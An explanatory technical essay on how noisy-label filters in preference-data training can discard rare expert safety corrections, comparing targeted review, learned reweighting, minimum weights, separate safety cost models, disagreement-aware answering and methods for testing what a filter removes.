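In the earlier example of 10,000 preference pairs, the filter discarded 160 correct safety corrections, 167 correct routine pairs and 1,176 wrong ones. Reviewing all 1,503 would be slow. Suppose a program tags pairs by topic, and it tags 90% of the discarded corrections and 5% of the other discards as safety. Reviewers then see 211 pairs, of which 144 are corrections. If they judge accurately, the training data will contain 184 of the 200 corrections instead of 40, and the share of correct labels will stay at about 96.6%.

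The result depends on who the reviewers are. If they recognize only half of the corrections they see, the total is 112. If they believe, like most of the original raters, that a painless gallstone is harmless, they will discard the specialist's warning a second time. The 16 corrections that the tag misses are also likely to be of kinds that nobody foresaw.

*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) suggests that asking the same expert again can reduce errors about as well as asking several people. With its noise setting at 0.1, the chance of a wrong label is almost zero by the third attempt. This is reasonable for slips of attention, which seldom happen three times in a row on the same item. But a rater who has never heard of the link between large gallstones and cancer will give the same wrong answer every time, so correcting this kind of mistake requires a different person.

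Much of targeted review still goes to correct labels. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (2025) studied this in software testing, where a person labels a program's test results. With 30% of labels wrong, a targeted relabelling request had a slightly better than even chance of hitting a wrong one, compared with 30% for a random request. Although rechecking correct labels doesn't help find errors, it is the reason to review when the goal is to rescue rare corrections.

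An AI judge costs less than a specialist. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most pairs and sends the uncertain ones to a slower, stronger language model. On reward-model benchmarks, this worked significantly better than sending random pairs at the same cost. However, if the reward model is confidently wrong about gallstones, those pairs may never reach the judge. To catch them, a developer would also have to send pairs where the reward model's confident prediction differs from the rater's choice.

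People can also abuse review queues. Anyone who learns which topics trigger a review can submit a thousand false warnings and raise the workload from 211 pairs to 1,211. A limit on reviews per account would help but would also slow down a specialist with many real corrections.

### Learning weights from a trusted set

Ren and colleagues let a small set of checked examples decide the weights of all the others. At each training step, the program does the following:

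1. It draws a batch of ordinary examples and a batch of trusted ones.
2. It works out how a tiny training step on each ordinary example would change the loss on the trusted ones.
3. It gives an example more weight the more it would lower that loss, and zero weight if it would raise it.
4. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 and takes the real training step.

Step 2 comes down to comparing directions. A training step on example i moves the model against that example's gradient, gᵢ. For a small step, the trusted loss falls in proportion to the dot product of gᵢ and the average gradient of the trusted examples, g_trusted, so the rule is

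wᵢ ∝ max(0, gᵢ · g_trusted)

Suppose a model has only two adjustable numbers, and g_trusted is (0.6, 0.2). A specialist's pair with gradient (0.9, 0) scores 0.54, a routine pair with gradient (0.1, 0.3) scores 0.12, and a careless rater's pair with gradient (−0.5, 0.1) scores −0.28. After rescaling, their weights are 0.82, 0.18 and 0.

This rule can give more weight to the high-loss pairs that trimming would remove first. Surprising pairs have larger gradients in DPO, so a surprising pair whose gradient points the same way as the trusted examples' gradients gets more weight than a routine pair.

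Ren and colleagues tested the rule on both rare classes and wrong labels. In one experiment, a network learned to tell handwritten fours from nines using 5,000 images, with up to 200 nines for every four. Ten checked images, balanced between the two digits, limited the rise in the error rate to about two percentage points, while the other methods did far worse. In a second experiment, they changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to a single class, which imitates raters who overlook things. With ten checked images per class, the rule reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for ordinary training.

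Much of that second gain came from simply having checked images. When Ren and colleagues stopped ordinary training early and then continued it on the same checked images, accuracy reached 85.2%. When errors were spread evenly over the classes, random weights gave 86.1% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for learned weights. Learned weights helped most clearly on CIFAR-100, where they gave 59.3% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for the best alternative. The method takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

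Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* that this kind of weighting passes through three stages in very wide networks. First, correctly labeled examples gain weight and mislabeled ones lose it. The mislabeled examples then stay at zero weight while the model learns the trusted set. Once the loss on the trusted set is close to zero, its gradient is too, so approximation errors dominate the comparison and mislabeled examples can regain weight. A developer could freeze the example weights before that happens.

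The proof assumes that examples of the same class have similar gradients and that examples of different classes have opposing gradients. A rare correction can break this assumption. If the only medical questions in the trusted set are ones where reassurance is right, the set's gradient will oppose the gradient of the specialist's pair, and the rule will give the pair zero weight.

#### A trusted set for preference pairs

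In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) apply learned weights to DPO. A small network sets each preference pair's weight from the difference between the two answers' rewards and their sum. They trained one version of this network on preference pairs with clean labels. For another version, which needed no checked labels, they translated each prompt into Chinese and back, and rewarded weights that led the model to rank the answers the same way for both wordings.

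The table shows how often the resulting models beat ordinary DPO in 800 comparisons judged by GPT-5.1. Ties count against the win rate, so a model with a win rate below 50% can still have more wins than losses.

| Task and share of reversed pairs | Clean trusted set | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 52.8% | 61.6% |
| Summaries, 30% | 61.9% | 61.1% |
| Summaries, 40% | 62.6% | 61.1% |
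| Dialogue, 20% | 58.9% | 65.1% |
| Dialogue, 30% | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| Dialogue, 40% | 39.0% | 40.6% |

The consistency check did at least as well as the trusted set in most settings, so it seems an easy way to guard against random errors, but it does little to protect rare corrections. A model that wrongly ranks reassurance about gallstones above the correct answer will probably do so in both wordings, so the check would not detect the error.

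The trusted set has limited power in this design because each example's weight depends only on its rewards. A specialist's correction and a careless mistake with the same two reward values get the same weight, even if they concern different subjects. Ren and colleagues' rule can distinguish them because it compares each example's whole gradient with those of the trusted examples. Qu and colleagues warn that a small set can be unrepresentative even when its labels are correct.

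Whoever chooses the trusted set has a lot of influence over the result. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 100 checked images were used to set the weights of nearly 50,000 others, so a few bad entries could do far more damage than the same number of bad ordinary examples. Developers would need to restrict who can edit the set and record why each entry is there.

### Keeping a minimum weight

The simplest change to a filter is to give the pairs it would discard a small positive weight instead of zero. If each discarded pair in the 10,000-pair example gets a weight of 0.2, the 160 discarded corrections count as 32 full ones, which brings the total weight of corrections to 72 when added to the 40 that the filter kept. The 1,176 discarded errors also count as 235 full ones, so correct labels fall from 96.5% to 94.0% of the total weight.

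| Treatment of suspect pairs | Total weight of safety corrections | Correct share of total weight | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all at full weight | 200 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Discard all | 40 | 96.5% | 0 |
| Minimum weight of 0.2 | 72 | 94.0% | 0 |
| Review those with the topic tag | 184 | 96.6% | 211 |

A minimum weight needs no reviewers and almost no computation, but it applies equally to corrections and errors. Raising the corrections' total weight to 180 would take a minimum of 0.875, which would let back in about as many errors as a looser loss threshold. A minimum does keep every kind of example in training, including kinds that nobody has thought to protect.

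Learned weights provide some evidence that a filter doesn't have to reduce the weight of suspect pairs to zero. With 20% of the summary pairs reversed, Qu and colleagues found that reversed pairs kept an average weight of 0.33, compared with 0.72 for the others. The model trained with these weights still beat ordinary DPO in 62% of comparisons. With 40% of the dialogue pairs reversed, the averages were 0.50 and 0.52, so the weights barely distinguished the two groups.

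Long training can cancel the effect of a minimum weight. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Runtian Zhai and colleagues that, if every weight stays above zero, many weighting schemes may do no better than ordinary training in very large networks with standard losses. Such a network can eventually fit every example that has any weight, including the errors. A developer who sets a minimum therefore also needs to stop training early or limit how closely the model fits the data.

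The gallstone case is different because no model can fit both the specialist's pick and the thousand opposing picks on the same pair, so the weights matter however long training lasts. If the specialist's pick has a weight of 0.2, the specialist's answer ends up with a 1 in 5,001 chance of winning, compared with 1 in 1,001 under ordinary training. This is slightly better than discarding the pick, but the difference is too small for patients to notice.

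A minimum weight also guarantees some influence to people who deliberately submit false feedback. Someone who adds 500 false pairs keeps at least as much weight as 100 full-weight pairs, even if the filter identifies all of them.

### A separate model for safety

Safety corrections are easy to lose partly because they share a dataset with thousands of judgments about style and usefulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected judgments of safety and helpfulness separately. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

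A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a separate cost model learns from the safety judgments. The cost model learns both to give the more harmful answer in a pair a higher cost, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and to give unsafe answers a cost above zero and safe ones a cost below zero. The language model then trains to maximize its average reward while keeping its average cost under a limit.

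To enforce the limit, the program trains on the reward minus λ times the cost. It raises λ while the average cost is too high and lowers it once the model is safe enough. Suppose a reassuring answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a cautious one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. When λ is 0.5, the reassuring answer scores 2 and the cautious one scores 1.5. When λ is 1, the reassuring answer scores 1 and the cautious one scores 2, so training favours the cautious answer.

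Dai and colleagues applied this three times to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Before the second and third rounds, they wrote new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people rated the final model as more helpful than the original. The new prompts probably account for part of the fall. The first round allows a cleaner comparison, because they also trained a model on the same answers with a single overall preference for each pair. That model became more helpful, but its safety improved much less.

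Asking separate questions also made the labels less noisy. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when one judgment had to cover both. Some of the apparent noise in ordinary preference data may therefore come from combining two questions into one, and asking them separately would leave less noise to filter.

This arrangement would keep a helpfulness filter from removing safety judgments. But a filter applied to the safety data could still discard judgments about a rare kind of harm. The arrangement also wouldn't supply knowledge that crowdworkers lack. If they didn't know about the gallstone risk, their labels would teach the cost model that the reassuring answer is safe.

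The limit applies to the average cost, which can hide rare disasters. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is still below the limit of zero. Dai and colleagues started with a limit on every answer but switched to the average because the stricter version is hard to train.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds one that holds with high probability. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the cost model, so the method would still pass the gallstone answer. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that handle images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) extends it by balancing reward against cost as the model generates text, leaving the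 model itself unchanged.

Dai and colleagues describe the cost as substantial, since people must judge every answer for safety as well as usefulness. They paid crowdworkers roughly $7 to $9 an hour, and medical specialists would cost far more. The safety label is also open to abuse. Raters who mark unwelcome opinions as harmful could teach a model to avoid those opinions, and the constraint would then enforce the raters' view more strongly than an ordinary preference would.

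### Letting disagreement affect the answer

A developer can also leave disagreement in place and deal with it when the model answers. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, have a language model write several answers and choose among them with a score that counts low ratings heavily:

score = −(1/β) × ln(average of e^(−β × rating))

When β is close to zero, the score is close to the ordinary average. As β rises, the score moves towards the lowest rating. Suppose a thousand people rate the reassuring gallstone answer 9 and the specialist rates it 1. The average is 8.99. With β at 1, the score is 7.6, so a plainer answer that everyone rates 8 would win. The specialist's single rating changes the outcome without anyone deciding in advance that the specialist is right.

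The version of the method that did best in tests with human ratings takes all the answers that score close to the highest and picks the one with the least disagreement. It raised the average rating from 7.56 to 8.08 and reduced the typical spread between raters from 0.67 to 0.55. The gains were largest on the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, where the average rose from 7.62 to 8.34.

Deployed systems seldom have several human ratings for a new answer, so Zou and colleagues also developed a substitute, which is to reword each answer several times and measure how much a reward model's score varies. This method found 64 of the 100 prompts on which people disagreed most, compared with 20 expected by chance, and added only 1.5% to 3.2% to response time.

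With the substitute, the method depends on what the reward model has learned. If a filter removed the specialist's warnings before training, the reward model may score the reassuring answer highly in every wording, and the method will then detect no disagreement. Careful answering can use only the dissent that survived training.

With human ratings, the calculation that lets one specialist change the outcome also gives one hostile rater nearly a veto. The developer can limit this by lowering β, but that also reduces the specialist's influence. The method may also favour bland answers on topics where a good answer is bound to annoy someone.

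### Testing what a filter removes

A developer can measure retention directly with a procedure in four steps:

1. Before filtering, plant examples with verified labels for each kind of judgment that needs protection, without telling the filter which they are.
2. Run the filter and report the share of planted examples that it keeps, separately for each kind. For a method that only reduces weights, report the average weight instead.
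3. Have qualified people judge a random sample of everything the filter discarded.
4. Train one model with the filter and one without, and compare them on rare cases that neither has seen.

Planting more examples lets the developer put a tighter limit on the filter's discard rate. If the filter discards a share d of some kind of example, the chance that 60 independent ones all survive is (1 − d)⁶⁰, which is 5% when d is 4.9%. So if none of the 60 disappears, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true discard rate is below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 examples with no losses. If three of the 60 disappear, the estimated discard rate is 5%, but the upper limit is about 12%.

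Severe failures take far fewer examples to find. The filter in the 10,000-pair example discards 80% of safety corrections. If a developer had planted five such corrections, the chance of all five surviving would have been about one in 3,000.

These limits apply to one kind at a time, so checking ten kinds takes ten sets of examples. They also assume that the examples are independent. Sixty rewordings of the gallstone question test the filter on gallstones but provide little evidence about how it handles drug interactions.

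#### Reviewing a random sample of discards

Planting can only test kinds of example that someone has thought of, but a random sample of the discards can turn up others. In the running example, 160 of the 1,503 discarded pairs are safety corrections, so a sample of 100 would contain about 11. If the developer found 11, they could estimate that the filter had removed about 165 corrections, with a 95% range of roughly 85 to 285. This estimate is imprecise but more than enough to show a serious problem.

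Random samples often miss very rare kinds of correction. If the filter had discarded only eight corrections of some kind, a sample of 100 would have a 58% chance of missing all of them. The reviewers should also see some pairs that the filter kept, without knowing which pairs were kept and which were discarded. Otherwise they may assume that every pair is wrong.

Questions of value need a different standard, because a minority view can't be checked against a known correct answer. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that expert checks work poorly for preference data because annotators can legitimately differ. They propose checking whether each annotator is consistent instead. For a minority group, a developer could plant judgments that its members repeat when asked again, then check whether the filter keeps them, even if outside experts disagree with those judgments.

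#### Comparing models with and without the filter

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) is a good template for the comparison in step 4. It removed suspect examples from image datasets and retrained each model with the same training settings and random seed. As a control, it also removed the same number of examples at random. Removing the suspect examples raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Random removal changed accuracy by less than two points either way, so the smaller dataset does not explain the gain.

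On average, 93.7% of the examples this method removed had wrong labels, compared with 75.3% when the same number were removed by loss. Better detection helps, but these are averages over whole datasets, and the correct examples that were removed could all belong to one rare kind. A developer needs the same three-way comparison on a test set of rare cases.

That test set needs about 90 cases for each model to give a developer an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 50%. Using the same cases for both models usually reduces the number needed. Developers must not run the filter on this set or let anyone tuning the filter use it. Otherwise, a good score will show only that the filter suits those cases. The main drawback is the extra training runs.

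### Golden questions and realistic plants

The nearest tested practice is the golden question, an item with a known answer that a company hides among an annotator's ordinary tasks. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how to choose such items for preference data. They wanted to measure annotators' effort so that a company could pay a bonus to those who take care, and they did not test what filters discard.

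One paper argues that golden questions need certain answers and the same format as the ordinary tasks. To find candidates, it ranks pairs by how far a reward model's prediction is from 50% and takes the most certain ones. On most of the six datasets it examined, the reward model matched the human choice on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. People can then check the candidates by hand.

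An experiment with 90 annotators supports the point about format. Some annotators got golden questions chosen in this way, which looked like ordinary questions, and others got obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The gap in accuracy on the remaining tasks between those who passed and those who failed was larger in the first group. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, because annotators can learn to recognize a small set.

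A filter test needs the same realism but nearly the opposite choice of examples. Good examples to plant are those where experts are certain of the answer but the reward model gives it low probability. Pairs where the model confidently predicts people's choice have the lowest losses, so almost any filter will keep them. If a developer planted 60 of these, all 60 would probably survive, and the calculation would put the upper limit on the share of corrections discarded at 5%, even for a filter that discards 80% of real ones.

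Planted corrections should also resemble real ones in who submits them and how many there are. A filter that scores raters may score a new account higher than a specialist whose picks have often contradicted the model, so it could keep a planted correction from the new account but discard the specialist's real one. Planting sixty similar corrections in one run can teach the model the right answer, which lowers their losses and makes the filter look safer than it is. A developer could avoid this by spreading them over several trial runs.

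Invented examples will always differ somewhat from real ones, so it is better to find real corrections and verify them. A random sample of tagged pairs, taken before the filter runs, is a fairer source than the discards. A test made only of corrections from the discards would exaggerate the filter's losses, because the filter has already removed all of them. If the topic tag marks 90% of all corrections and 5% of all other pairs, about 27% of the tagged pairs are corrections. Finding 60 would take about 220 reviews, compared with 3,000 without the tag. The developer would also need to review some untagged pairs to find corrections that the tag misses.
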